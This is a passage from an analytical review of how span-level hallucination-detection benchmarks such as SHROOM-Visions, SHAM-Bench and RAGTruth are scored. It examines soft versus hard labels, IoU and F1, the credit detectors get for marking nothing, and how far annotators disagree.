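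Few characters have more than one mark, so the soft labels rank the characters in almost the same order as the any-mark label does. In SHROOM-Visions, the two scores therefore measure nearly the same thing. This is probably one reason the top team differed between the two scores only in Italian, whereas in Mu-SHROOM it differed in nine of 14 languages. Vázquez and colleagues also found a strong linear relationship between the teams' IoU and ρ.

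Marks made by only one annotator do not all indicate errors. Ehsan and colleagues noticed that some annotators marked accurate elaboration around a wrong detail, or statements that were correct but hard to verify, such as a location inferred from the scenery. The guidelines told annotators to mark "This is a beach in Thailand" under a picture of a generic tropical beach, but not "This is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Many photographs fall between these two cases.

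The figure of 80 to 86% also counts characters rather than errors, so long marks weigh heavily in it. The 10% of answers with the most marked text contain more than half of all marked characters. Suppose three people mark the same ten-character error in a 500-character answer, and one of them also marks the rest of the answer. Then 98% of the marked characters have only one mark. The majority label covers just the error, but a detector that marks exactly that error has an IoU of 0.02 against the any-mark label, which covers the whole answer.

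The any-mark rule does better than the majority rule when only one of the three annotators notices a misread sign. The majority label is then empty, so a detector that finds the misreading scores 0.

### A committee of five models

Several teams tried to reproduce the soft label directly by having a group of models vote as the annotators had. Ehsan and colleagues, the Vroom-Vroom team, used five models. They fine-tuned four open models on different samples of SHEEP so that their mistakes would be less alike. The fifth was an unmodified Gemma 4 with six worked examples in its prompt. Each model copied out the answer with tags around the hallucinated text. Each tag contained a type and a confidence value of 0.33, 0.67 or 1, the predicted share of three human annotators who would agree. The prompt told the models to mark a doubtful span with the lowest value instead of leaving it out, which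 suits the any-mark rule.

The team then counted, for each character, how many models had marked it, and added up their confidences:

p(c) = (p₁(c) + p₂(c) + p₃(c) + p₄(c) + p₅(c)) / 5

A model that did not mark the character contributes 0. A word's probability is 0.20 if two models mark it with confidences of 0.33 and 0.67, or if only one model marks it with a confidence of 1. But the team kept only characters with at least two votes, so it would keep the word in the first case and drop it in the second.

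Dividing by five rather than by the number of votes matters for ρ, because otherwise a word that one model marked at 0.67 would get the same probability as a word that all five marked at 0.67. The sum also has up to 16 possible values, compared with four for a single model.

The table shows the averages over the four languages. The team set aside the development answers from the training data and used them to choose the number of votes.

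| Votes required | ρ, development | IoU, development | ρ, contest | IoU, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.41 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Best single model | 0.47 | 0.43 | – | – |

The contest scores are higher partly because the test set includes the human-written answers. In English, the committee's ρ was 0.68 on those answers and 0.44 on random outputs.

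Requiring votes from two models worked better than requiring a simple majority of three in every language of the contest, on all three scores. The team's comparison of votes with human marks helps to explain why.

| Models that marked the character | Characters | Average number of annotators who marked it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 633,649 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 86,999 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 19,838 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 9,171 | 1.21 |
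| 4 | 5,968 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 5,260 | 2.07 |

With an IoU of about 0.49, marking a character raises the expected IoU if its chance of being in the reference is above one third. Characters with two votes had 0.74 marks on average. The chance that at least one annotator marked such a character is therefore between 0.25, if all three always marked the same characters, and 0.74, if no two ever did. Since most marked text in SHEEP has a single mark, the true figure is probably near the top of that range and well above one third. A three-vote rule leaves out these characters, which make up half of everything the committee marks.

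Including text with one vote lowered the average IoU from 0.45 to 0.41. By the same reasoning, it should have made little difference, because such text has a chance between 0.15 and 0.45. The likely reason for the drop is answers without any hallucination, where a stray vote from one model turns a score of 1 into 0. These answers would also explain why ρ fell, even though ranking text with one vote above text with none ought to improve the order, since it has four times as many human marks.

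Ehsan and colleagues concluded that disagreement among models tracks disagreement among annotators. The correlation between the number of model votes and the number of annotator marks was 0.39 over characters and 0.51 over answers. These correlations alone do not establish the claim, because they could arise even if the annotators never disagreed, as long as the models voted more often for real errors than for correct text.

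The last row of the table is better evidence. If a share s of the characters had two or three marks, the average number of marks per character could be at most 1 + 2s. An average of 2.07 therefore means that at least 54% of the characters marked by all five models were marked by two or three annotators, compared with 14 to 20% of all marked characters. So annotators are much more likely to agree when the models are unanimous.

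The table also shows that the committee covered only about 30% of the human marks. Multiplying each row's average by its number of characters gives about 154,000 human marks in total. Of these, 45% are on characters that no model marked, and another 26% are on characters with one vote, which the two-vote rule drops. The committee's average IoU is higher than 30% because each answer counts equally, so the few answers in which someone marked very long stretches have little influence.

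Running five large models on every answer takes a lot of computation. TÜRKSAT, the team that led in English, also began with a committee of models, and later trained smaller models to reproduce the committee's probabilities. Ehsan and colleagues tried probes, small classifiers that use the internal activations of one model as it processes the answer. Their best English probe had an IoU of 0.38, slightly above any of the five models on its own, but its ρ of 0.41 was well below the 0.46 of the five together. Adding probes to the five-model committee did not help, because the probes made much the same mistakes as the models.

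### Credit for marking nothing

The share of test answers that no annotator marked ranges from 15.5% in English to 25.5% in Chinese. The submitted systems left far more answers unmarked, on average from 30.7% in French to 46.0% in Chinese. Even if the systems had left unmarked every answer that no annotator marked, 44 to 51% of their empty predictions would have been for answers in which someone had marked a hallucination, and those predictions scored 0.

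The scoring gives detectors a reason to do this. Let e be the probability that the reference is empty, and let K be the IoU that a detector expects if it marks an answer that does contain a hallucination. Marking nothing earns e on average, and marking something earns (1 − e)K. Marking nothing is the better choice when

e > K / (1 + K).

This has the same form as the cutoff for a single character. With K = 0.4, the threshold is 0.29. A detector tuned for the score should therefore leave an answer unmarked even when it assigns a 70% probability to an annotator having found an error there. That would usually be a bad choice for someone relying on the detector to catch errors. The rule for ρ is the same, with the expected correlation in place of K.

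Kulakov and colleagues tuned their English detector on 202 answers, of which 43 were clean, so a detector that marked nothing would have had an IoU of 0.213. Their detector's IoU was 0.415 over all the answers but 0.326 on those with a hallucination. These figures imply that it left 32 of the 43 clean answers unmarked. Those 32 answers contributed 0.158 of the 0.415, or 38%.

This kind of credit can hide a real difference between detectors. The same team's system puts the answer into the prompt twice, so that the model can use words that come later in the text when it processes the second copy. As a control, the team trained a version that was given the answer only once. On 157 further answers, the control was clearly worse at locating errors. Its IoU on answers that contained errors was 0.235, compared with 0.294 for the full system. Over all 157 answers, the scores were much closer, at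 0.376 for the control and 0.385 for the full system. These scores imply that the control left 30 of the 33 clean answers unmarked, while the full system left 24. The six extra answers added 0.038 to the control's average, which nearly cancelled the 0.047 it lost on answers with errors.

The score for marking nothing, 0.21 on the 202 tuning answers, is also a better baseline than 0. The team's detector had an IoU of 0.42 on these answers with the image and 0.30 without it. Measured from 0.21, the detector kept only about 40% of its performance without the image, compared with about 70% when measured from 0. When the researchers gave it the wrong images, it marked almost every answer and scored 0.18, less than if it had marked nothing.

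Abebe and Moslem (2026) describe a similar gap in *SpanCalib-VLM*, where their English IoU was 0.91 on clean answers and 0.39 overall.

The contest overview lists *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*, a paper by Srinivas Harish (2026) about how leaving answers unmarked affects the scores. The actual share depends on the data. The table compares the score for marking nothing with the best IoU in several parts of the test set. The last column is an upper limit because the best detector may have marked some of the clean answers.

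| Test answers | IoU for marking nothing | Best IoU | Largest possible share from clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all | 0.155 | 0.487 | 32% |
| Chinese, all | 0.255 | 0.534 | 48% |
| English, human-written | 0.013 | 0.565 | 2% |
| English, random | 0.296 | 0.444 | 67% |
| Chinese, random | 0.480 | 0.579 | 83% |

Clean answers could have contributed at most about half of the best Chinese system's score, and less than half of the best English system's. Weak detectors can get a much larger share of their scores from clean answers. One team's fine-tuned model, entered as WINNAR749, had exactly the baseline's scores in all four languages, so its submission evidently contained no marks and all of its score came from clean answers.

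Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a separate measure for answers without hallucinations. Reporting IoU on the answers that annotators marked, along with the share of clean answers that the detector left unmarked, would separate the two abilities.

A majority rule would have made the problem worse. Averaged over the four languages, nobody marked anything in about 35% of the random test outputs, and in about another 44% some annotators marked something and others marked nothing. If only one person had marked something in half of that second group, the majority rule would have raised the share of empty references from 35% to at least 57%, and a detector could have scored 0.57 on the random outputs by marking nothing.

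### The best scores and how far to trust the ranking

The best scores averaged 0.58 for ρ and 0.51 for IoU, but these averages take the best team in each language.

| Language | Best ρ | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 (TÜRKSAT) | 0.49 (TÜRKSAT) |
| French | 0.59 (Vroom-Vroom) | 0.51 (Vroom-Vroom) |
| Italian | 0.56 (Vroom-Vroom) | 0.49 (TÜRKSAT) |
| Chinese | 0.61 (Vroom-Vroom) | 0.53 (Vroom-Vroom) |

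Over all four languages, Vroom-Vroom averaged 0.57 for ρ and 0.49 for IoU, and TÜRKSAT 0.56 and 0.50. Neither team was ahead on both.

Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test set 25,000 times and re-ranked the teams each time to see how much the order depended on which answers were in the test set. In English, TÜRKSAT led Vroom-Vroom on the typed score by 0.433 to 0.425, but it placed anywhere from 1st to 10th in the middle 95% of the resamples. The organisers concluded that leaderboard positions are much less certain than they look.

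That interval is probably too wide. The standard error is easy to calculate for the baseline that marks nothing, because it scores exactly 1 or 0 on each answer. Its average IoU over 1,201 English answers is 0.155, so its standard error is √(0.155 × 0.845/1,201), or 0.010, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.18. The published interval is 0.07 to 0.25, which is what a test of about 60 answers would give. For the typed score, the interval is 0.03 to 0.30, which is what about 30 answers would give. The simplest explanation is that each resample contained far fewer answers than the test set.

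Even with the full test set, the ranking of the top teams would still be uncertain. If typed scores on individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 and two teams' scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the teams is about 0.012. TÜRKSAT leads second place by 0.008, which is less than one standard error, and third place by 0.016, which is not much more than one. But it leads tenth place by 0.109, or about nine standard errors, so it would be extremely unlikely to fall to tenth.

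The kind of answer in the test set casts more doubt on the rankings than the number of answers does. On random English outputs, TÜRKSAT had the higher ρ, 0.49 to Vroom-Vroom's 0.44, but on human-written answers Vroom-Vroom led 0.68 to 0.65. Rankings on human-written and preselected answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 across the languages and scores. Rankings on random and human-written answers agreed less, with the lowest correlation, 0.58, on the typed score in Chinese. In Chinese, 48% of the random test outputs have an empty reference, compared with 5% of the human-written answers, so a team's rank on the random outputs depends heavily on how well its detector recognizes an answer with no errors.

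## SHAM-Bench: one hard label for every word

In SHROOM-Visions, scoring with soft labels put the teams in almost the same order as scoring with any-mark labels, so a benchmark might lose little by not recording what proportion of annotators marked each word. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) is such a benchmark. It merges six human-annotated datasets into 6,461 test examples, reduces all the annotations to yes-or-no labels for words, and scores detectors by F1. Huang and Lane were both on the University of California, Santa Cruz team whose members had agreed so little when they marked Mu-SHROOM answers themselves.

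The largest source is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of nearly 18,000 responses. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of summaries, has the most finely graded judgements.

| Source | Examples | Texts | What the source records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 2,675 | answers, business descriptions, news summaries | spans with one of four error types, some with an extra tag |
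| Zhou | 2,474 | summaries, translations | yes or no for each token |
| FaithBench | 745 | summaries | spans with one of three grades |
| FAVABench | 261 | answers to open questions | spans with a type of factual error |
| Mu-SHROOM (English) | 154 | answers to factual questions | proportions and majority labels |
| HalluEntity | 152 | biographies | true or false for each fact, mapped to names and other entities |

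A token, roughly a word, counts as hallucinated if any part of it lies inside a reference span. This removes some trivial disagreements, such as whether to mark a whole misspelled name or only its extra letter.

### The case for yes-or-no labels

Many detectors produce spans without the probabilities that a measure like ρ needs. Of the five word-level detectors that Huang and Lane compared, three are language models that only write out the hallucinated text. Mu-SHROOM's organisers filled in ones and zeros for such detectors, which limited the ρ that those detectors could reach. With yes-or-no labels, all five detectors can be scored the same way.

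A common format also lets researchers run one detector on many kinds of text. The table compares two detectors. The first is a Llama 2 model that Huang and Lane took from the RAGTruth project, which had trained it on RAGTruth's labels. The second is GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that they prompted to reason before answering. The last column gives the estimated score for marking nothing, where the sources give enough information.

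| Test set | Llama 2, trained on RAGTruth | GPT-5-mini | Marking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers | 0.865 | 0.603 | about 0.71 |
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 0.654 | 0.528 | about 0.31 |
| RAGTruth, news summaries | 0.835 | 0.541 | about 0.70 |
| FaithBench | 0.323 | 0.387 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| Zhou, summaries | 0.357 | 0.514 | 0.09 |
| Zhou, translations | 0.398 | 0.435 | – |
| FAVABench | 0.327 | 0.260 | – |
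| Mu-SHROOM (English) | 0.435 | 0.642 | 0.03 |
| HalluEntity | 0.354 | 0.525 | – |

The Llama model wins on all three parts of RAGTruth but loses to GPT-5-mini on five of the other six test sets. Someone who tested only on RAGTruth would therefore choose the weaker detector for most of the other test sets. Most of the gaps are too large for a few disputed words to explain, so the finding holds even without knowing how many annotators marked each word.

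There is also a theoretical argument for a single label, if it comes from one person. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that scoring against one rater per item is better than scoring against a panel's majority when the aim is to measure how useful a classifier's answers are to individuals who may disagree. Suppose everyone agrees about five of ten words and people split 60 to 40 on the other five. Detector A matches the majority on three clear words and all five contested ones, and detector B on all five clear words and two contested ones. Against the majority label, A scores 8 and B scores 7. But a person picked at random would agree with A on 6 words on average (3 + 5 × 0.6) and with B on 7.4 (5 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4).

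This argument gives SHAM-Bench little support, because many of its labels come from votes or adjudication. One person's labels are also noisy. A benchmark that keeps several people's labels can score a detector against each person and average the scores. The average has the same expected value as a score against one random person, but less noise. So the proof supports keeping each person's labels as much as it supports using yes-or-no labels.

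### Whether F1 and IoU rank detectors alike

Huang and Lane chose F1 over IoU partly because they expected the two to produce similar rankings, since each can be calculated from the other for a given pair of marks and labels. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, advises that the two will rank averaged results the same way in most applications, so reporting both adds nothing. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out that the two can rank results differently when each is averaged separately.

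SHAM-Bench averages F1 over examples, so the caution applies. An average F1 of m only fixes a range for the average IoU:

m / (2 − m) ≤ average IoU ≤ m

Over the six tasks, the Llama model's average F1 is 0.518, so its average IoU could be anywhere from 0.350, if every example has the same F1, to 0.518, if every example scores exactly 0 or 1. GPT-5-mini's average F1 is 0.498, so its average IoU could be anywhere from 0.332 to 0.498. These ranges overlap almost completely, so which model has the higher average IoU cannot be determined from the average F1 scores.

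Answers without hallucinations make a reversal more likely, because a detector that leaves one unmarked scores 1 on both measures. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are clean. Detector C leaves all 50 unmarked and has an F1 of 0.30 on each of the other 50, while detector D leaves only 40 unmarked and has an F1 of 0.52 on each answer with an error. D leads on F1, 0.66 to 0.65, but C leads on IoU, 0.59 to 0.58. Scoring by IoU would therefore probably widen the Llama model's lead over GPT-5-mini, since more of the Llama model's score comes from clean answers.

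Large gaps would survive the change of measure, and for those the claim is good enough. How Huang and Lane average across tasks matters more. They give each task equal weight, so one biography counts as much as 24 summaries. Weighting every example equally reverses part of the ranking:

| Detector | Average over tasks | Average over examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.534 |
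| GPT-5-mini | 0.498 | 0.504 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.557 |

LettuceDetect, a small token classifier also trained on RAGTruth, moves from third place to first. Weighting the tasks equally is defensible, because RAGTruth and Zhou together supply 80% of the examples and would otherwise dominate. But which of the three detectors is best depends on the weights.

### The same F1 on different tasks

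SHAM-Bench evidently scores clean answers by the usual all-or-nothing rule, since Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 0.13 on them when it answered directly and 0.67 when it reasoned first.

The share of clean answers differs greatly between the sources. Across RAGTruth, 29% of the answers to questions contain a hallucination. Niu and colleagues drew the test questions at random, so a detector that marks nothing should score about 0.71 on them, which is higher than GPT-5-mini's 0.603. On Zhou's summaries, 91% of which contain a hallucination, marking nothing scores 0.09. A score of 0.5 would therefore be very poor on the first set and respectable on the second, although both sets are scored by average word-level F1.

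The estimate of 0.71 may even be low. Olmo 3, another model that Huang and Lane prompted, scored 0.790 on these answers at both the word level and the sentence level. Partial overlaps would normally give different scores at the two levels, so nearly all of the 0.790 probably came from answers that the model correctly left unmarked.

Clean answers also account for much of the benefit of reasoning. Huang and Lane report that reasoning improved every model on every task, but in their results Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on biographies (0.362 to 0.328) and translations (0.347 to 0.338). Its score on RAGTruth's answers rose from 0.176 to 0.647. Reasoning mostly helped this model leave correct text unmarked, which is valuable, but did little to help it find errors.

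### How RAGTruth settled its annotators' differences

Two annotators independently marked hallucinated spans in every RAGTruth response. They assigned each span one of four types, based on whether it contradicted the source or added baseless information, and whether the error was evident or subtle. If their annotations differed considerably, a third review followed. Niu and colleagues do not define "considerably" or explain whose boundary they kept when the difference was small.

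The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. If each found a hallucination in 43% of responses, the share in the final labels, they would agree on 51% of responses by chance. Their agreement on responses was therefore 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is high for this kind of work. That still leaves about 1,460 responses (8.2%) on which two trained annotators disagreed, and the final labels don't mark these as less certain than the rest.

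Niu and colleagues did preserve some doubtful cases. They tagged 1,928 of the 14,289 spans as possibly true but absent from the source, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. They tagged another 1,642 because a model had treated an empty field in a business record as a "no". An empty field for outdoor seating, for example, doesn't support "no outdoor seating", because the restaurant may have some. The tags let users apply a more lenient definition of hallucination.

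SHAM-Bench's yes-or-no labels omit these tags, which together cover up to 25% of RAGTruth's spans. The tags matter a great deal for some models. In GPT-4's business descriptions, 209 of the 354 hallucinated spans came from empty fields. A company that treats an empty field as a "no" would count only the other 145.

### Questionable, benign and unwanted

Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and asked annotators to give each doubtful span one of three labels.

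- **Questionable:** people may differ over whether it is a hallucination. A train is 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary has "almost 3 hours".
- **Benign:** it is a hallucination, but general knowledge or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it. The source gives the price of "Tesla's Model S", and the summary adds that Tesla makes the car.
- **Unwanted:** it is a hallucination and not benign. The source has "I ate the pizza", and the summary has "I tossed away the pizza".

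Huang and Lane converted these labels to yes or no without stating which labels count as yes. Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable spans, but not benign ones, when they scored detectors. The choice makes a large difference. Averaged over the ten models that wrote the summaries, 56% of summaries contain something unwanted, 67% something unwanted or questionable, and 77% at least one span of any kind. Marking nothing would therefore score anywhere from 0.44 down to 0.23. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often added benign details, and it falls from fourth place among the models to joint seventh when they count. (These percentages come from the first version of the data. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a larger version with 750 summaries, which SHAM-Bench uses.)

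A soft label would not have preserved these grades, because it records only how many people marked something. Suppose three annotators judged the examples above as follows.

| Summary | Three annotators' judgements | Share who marked it | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "almost 3 hours" | questionable, questionable, questionable | 1.00 | yes |
| Tesla makes the Model S | benign, benign, benign | 1.00 | yes |
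| "I tossed away the pizza" | unwanted, not marked, not marked | 0.33 | no |

The two harmless additions have the highest possible soft label, and the only real contradiction has the lowest that a marked span can have. A grade can also come from one annotator, whereas a proportion needs several. Of the three grades, "questionable" is closest to a soft label because it is one annotator's prediction that others would disagree. But if all three annotators choose it, they agree that the case is debatable, which a proportion cannot represent.

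Annotators find the grades themselves hard to apply. Bao and colleagues took the worst label each annotator used in a summary and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but 0.58 once "questionable" became a separate category. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, it was sometimes as low as 0. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences, although the instructions encouraged them to keep their labels if they felt confident. Merging the grades therefore removes some unreliable distinctions as well as useful ones.

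### How far to trust the count of labelling errors

The spans GPT-5-mini marked overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 reference spans, or 74.9%. Huang and Lane suggest that many of the model's apparent errors are disagreements over where a span begins and ends.

The overlap could be as small as one word. Where GPT-5-mini marked too much, its spans averaged 23 words longer than the reference, and where it marked too little, they averaged 31 words shorter. Reference spans average only about seven words. If a detector marks 30 words that include a whole seven-word span, it finds the entire error but has an F1 of 0.38.

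Marks that long can also overlap an error by chance. In a 97-word answer, the average length in SHAM-Bench, a 30-word mark has 68 possible starting points, and 36 of them make it overlap a given seven-word span near the middle. A randomly placed mark would therefore overlap the span more than half the time. This makes the 74.9% a generous estimate of how often GPT-5-mini recognized the problem, and it does not count marks on correct text.

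A low score may be weak evidence against a detector, as one published example shows. A model translated part of a Chinese patent, writing "plug" where the reference translation has "socket" and "uphill slopes" where it has "lift-off ramps". Judging by the scores, the reference label covers two tokens and GPT-5-mini marked 24, with one in common, which gives an F1 of 0.08. But the translation has more than two wrong words, so the low score is at least partly due to the label.

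Huang and Lane used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, to classify the reason for each of the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed entirely. It classed 64% as labelling errors, 14% as overgeneralizations, 11% as unsupported details, 7% as misattributions and 3% as subjective language. If these classifications are correct, at least 16% of all the reference spans in SHAM-Bench are faulty, and GPT-5-mini found 89% of the valid spans, compared with 75% of all reference spans.

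The category is much broader than its name suggests. Besides spans that the source supports, it includes acceptable paraphrases, "modest" inferences, fragments, duplicates and boundary differences. A modest inference is close to what Bao and colleagues call benign. If SHAM-Bench counts benign spans as hallucinated, GPT-5.4 could class a span as a labelling error when the annotator had graded it correctly and the merger had discarded the grade.

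The merger may have created other apparent errors by changing the reference text. Mu-SHROOM's annotators checked answers against Wikipedia, while the detectors in SHAM-Bench are given text that GPT-5 retrieved. The same applies to FAVABench and HalluEntity. An annotator may have had good evidence for a mark that looks unjustified beside the new text.

GPT-5.4 is also a poor choice of referee between people and GPT-5-mini. Models from one developer may overlook the same things, and the spans in question are precisely those to which a related model had not objected. Suppose that GPT-5.4 recognizes every labelling error but wrongly excuses a share f of genuine hallucinations. The true share of labelling errors is then

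(0.64 − f) / (1 − f),

which is 49% if f is 0.3 and only 28% if f is 0.5. Huang and Lane did not check the classifications by hand, and they describe them as approximate. They could have estimated f by having people re-examine a sample, preferably people who could see the model's reasons. Without that, the 64% is good evidence that the labels contain a fair number of faults, but not a measurement of how many.

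The analysis starts from spans that annotators marked, so it cannot find the errors they missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined version and finds 1,546 cases that differ. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked nothing. The refined version adds 3,540 spans, of which 39% are generalizations that the source does not support and 25% are numerical or logical inconsistencies. If these additions are right, a detector that finds an error in one of the 676 answers scores 0 on that answer under the original labels, while one that misses the error scores 1.

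### PsiloQA and ToolHACE

Two other recent benchmarks use hard labels with different scores. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) presented PsiloQA, a dataset of answers in 14 languages in which GPT-4o marked the spans. They put the cost of this marking at $535 and estimated that human marking of RAGTruth's question answers had cost about $3,000.

SHAM-Bench scores detectors by IoU and average precision. To compute average precision, a program sorts the characters by the detector's probabilities, highest first, and records the precision at each hallucinated character. If the first and third of four sorted characters are hallucinated, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and their average is 0.83. Like ρ, average precision needs no cutoff, but it works with yes-or-no reference labels, so it can test a detector's ordering when the proportions are unknown.

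The results justify using both scores. Three methods that estimate a model's uncertainty had exactly the same IoU in English, 45.69%, although Rykov and colleagues had tuned a cutoff for each, most likely because every tuned cutoff was low enough to mark whole answers. Their average precisions differed, at 59%, 63% and 64%. In French, a method based on GPT-4o and the best trained classifier ranked characters about equally well, with average precisions of 71% and 74%, but only the classifier marked spans usefully, with an IoU of 56% compared with 10% for the GPT-4o method.

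Rykov and colleagues also had three people mark 100 English answers. To compare these marks with GPT-4o's, they combined them by the any-mark rule for IoU and averaged them for average precision. They therefore used both hard and soft labels to check a dataset that publishes only hard ones. GPT-4o's IoU with the combined marks was 71%, while the average IoU between pairs of people was 77%. They acknowledge that one model's judgement may be biased, and suggest averaging the spans of several models in future, which would produce soft labels.

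Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, avoided most of the disagreement by inserting the errors. Their dataset tests whether an answer is faithful to the output of a tool, such as a program that converts colours. In one example, the tool returned a red value of 184 and the answer repeats it. A script then changes the tool's output to 95, which makes "184" in the answer an error at a known position. The dataset also has naturally occurring errors, which language models marked.

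A detector's span counts as correct if its IoU with a reference span is at least 0.75, and F1 is calculated over spans. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to reward detectors for finding errors as coherent pieces of text, which character overlap does not do. A detector can no longer earn credit by marking scattered words or the whole text.

The threshold is strict for short errors. A detector that marks "R=184" instead of "184" has an IoU of 0.60 and gets no credit, whereas one that marks 30 unnecessary characters beside a 100-character error has an IoU of 0.77 and gets full credit. This may partly explain why the best model had a span F1 of 72% on contradicted values, which are usually short, and 83% on unsupported additions. For whole answers, where boundaries do not matter, its scores were 93% and 96%, respectively.

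Ten people checked the labels on 500 examples and agreed with 90 to 97% of them, depending on the category. They could already see the labels, which usually produces more agreement than marking a text from scratch. When they disagreed, they typically accepted the span but disputed the type of error.

### When one label is enough

Inserted errors are the clearest case for a single hard label. If a script has changed 184 to 95, a reader who doesn't notice has made a mistake, and a soft label of 0.67 would only measure how attentive the readers were. Where the labelled span starts and ends is still a convention, but the same convention applies throughout the dataset.

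A single label also works for naturally occurring errors when most disagreement comes from slips. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), another benchmark that turns majority votes into yes-or-no labels, trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If two such annotators answered yes or no and made mistakes independently, they would be right in 92% of the cases where they agreed. The 89% is close to that, so combining annotators removed many real mistakes.

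Huang and Lane believe that faulty labels are unlikely to change the ranking of detectors. This holds if the faults are unrelated to the detectors. If 16% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a detector with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.16 + 0.68a, so the gaps between detectors shrink by about a third but their order stays the same. The condition fails for detectors trained on the same annotators' labels. A model trained on RAGTruth can learn its annotators' labeling habits, including their mistakes, and 41% of SHAM-Bench comes from RAGTruth.

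Confirming a small difference between detectors requires more than one label per word. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) uses simulations based on real annotations to show that ignoring how each annotator behaves across items makes differences between models look much more significant than they are. It recommends more annotators per item. A user of SHAM-Bench can resample the examples to test the Llama model's lead of 0.02 over GPT-5-mini, but cannot test whether the lead would hold with different annotators.

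That user also can't tell whether a detector missed an error that everyone marked or one that only a bare majority marked. Similarly, a false alarm may be on text that nobody marked or on text that five of 11 people marked. The share of hallucinated text in the English Mu-SHROOM examples suggests that these examples use the majority label, so the five answers in which no mark had majority support count as clean.

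Some of this information still exists and could be added to SHAM-Bench. Each record has four fields, for the question, context, response and hallucinated spans, and a fifth could hold RAGTruth's tags, FaithBench's grades and Mu-SHROOM's proportions. Users could still use F1 to compare detectors that don't output probabilities, and they could check whether the ranking holds when they leave out the doubtful spans.

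## Four studies of whether disagreement is information or error

Adding the proportions back to a dataset such as SHAM-Bench is worthwhile only if they reflect something about the text, not just misreadings, differing rules or random clicks.

### Correcting answers instead of highlighting errors

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, had people correct the 150 Chinese test answers of Mu-SHROOM instead of highlighting the errors. They thought annotators who only highlight may overlook small mistakes because they never see how the corrected text would read. A word processor recorded the changes, and every token a participant deleted (here probably a single Chinese character) counted as marked. Forty participants each rewrote 15 answers in about an hour, half using Google and half using GPT-4o to check facts, so each answer has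 four rewrites.

The team had four hypotheses:

- People with GPT-4o would work faster than people with Google, and would delete and insert more. There was no significant difference.
- People with a background in computer science would also work faster, delete more and insert more. They actually deleted less, 3,246 tokens over 15 answers compared with 4,068 for the others.
- Answers to open-ended questions would have more deletions, more insertions and lower agreement. Only the insertions increased.
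- Rewriting would identify more hallucinated text than highlighting, with higher agreement. The results supported both parts.

The table shows the evidence on the amount of text, in tokens per answer.

| Share of people who marked the token | Highlighting | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 195 | 269 |
| At least three quarters | 87 | 226 |
| All | 30 | 157 |

The first row overstates the difference because "at least half" of four rewriters includes two-to-two splits, which the majority rule would leave out. Under that rule, rewriting marks 226 tokens and highlighting marks at most 195.

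The rewriters were unanimous much more often. Each deleted 237 tokens per answer on average, so the four rewrites of an answer contain about 948 deletions. Given the counts in the table, this means that, on average, all four people deleted the same 157 tokens, exactly three deleted another 69, two another 44 and one another 27. About 9% of the deleted tokens were therefore deleted by only one person, whereas 80 to 86% of the marked characters in SHEEP were marked by only one annotator.

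The original Chinese labels were unanimous less often partly because up to six annotators highlighted each answer, compared with four rewriters. If each rewriter had an independent 87% chance of deleting a token, four rewriters would all delete it 57% of the time and six would all delete it 43% of the time. But the annotators unanimously highlighted only 15% of the tokens that at least half of them highlighted, so the number of people doesn't fully explain the gap.

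Liu and colleagues also report average agreement of 0.76 for rewriting and 0.46 for highlighting, but the second figure looks too low. Their measure counts agreement on unmarked text as well as marked text, so it can't be lower than IoU on the same marks. Mu-SHROOM's organisers reported an IoU of 0.58 for Chinese. Liu and colleagues' calculation for highlighting may have left out text that nobody had marked.

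Some of the extra deletions were not errors. When asked for David Sandberg's first film as a director, a model named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and added that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. One participant changed the film to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence no longer made sense after the correction. Participants who rewrite an answer may therefore have to delete true statements as well as false ones.

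The participants could also use Google, whereas the original annotators used only Wikipedia. No group highlighted errors using Google, so the study can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of easier searching.

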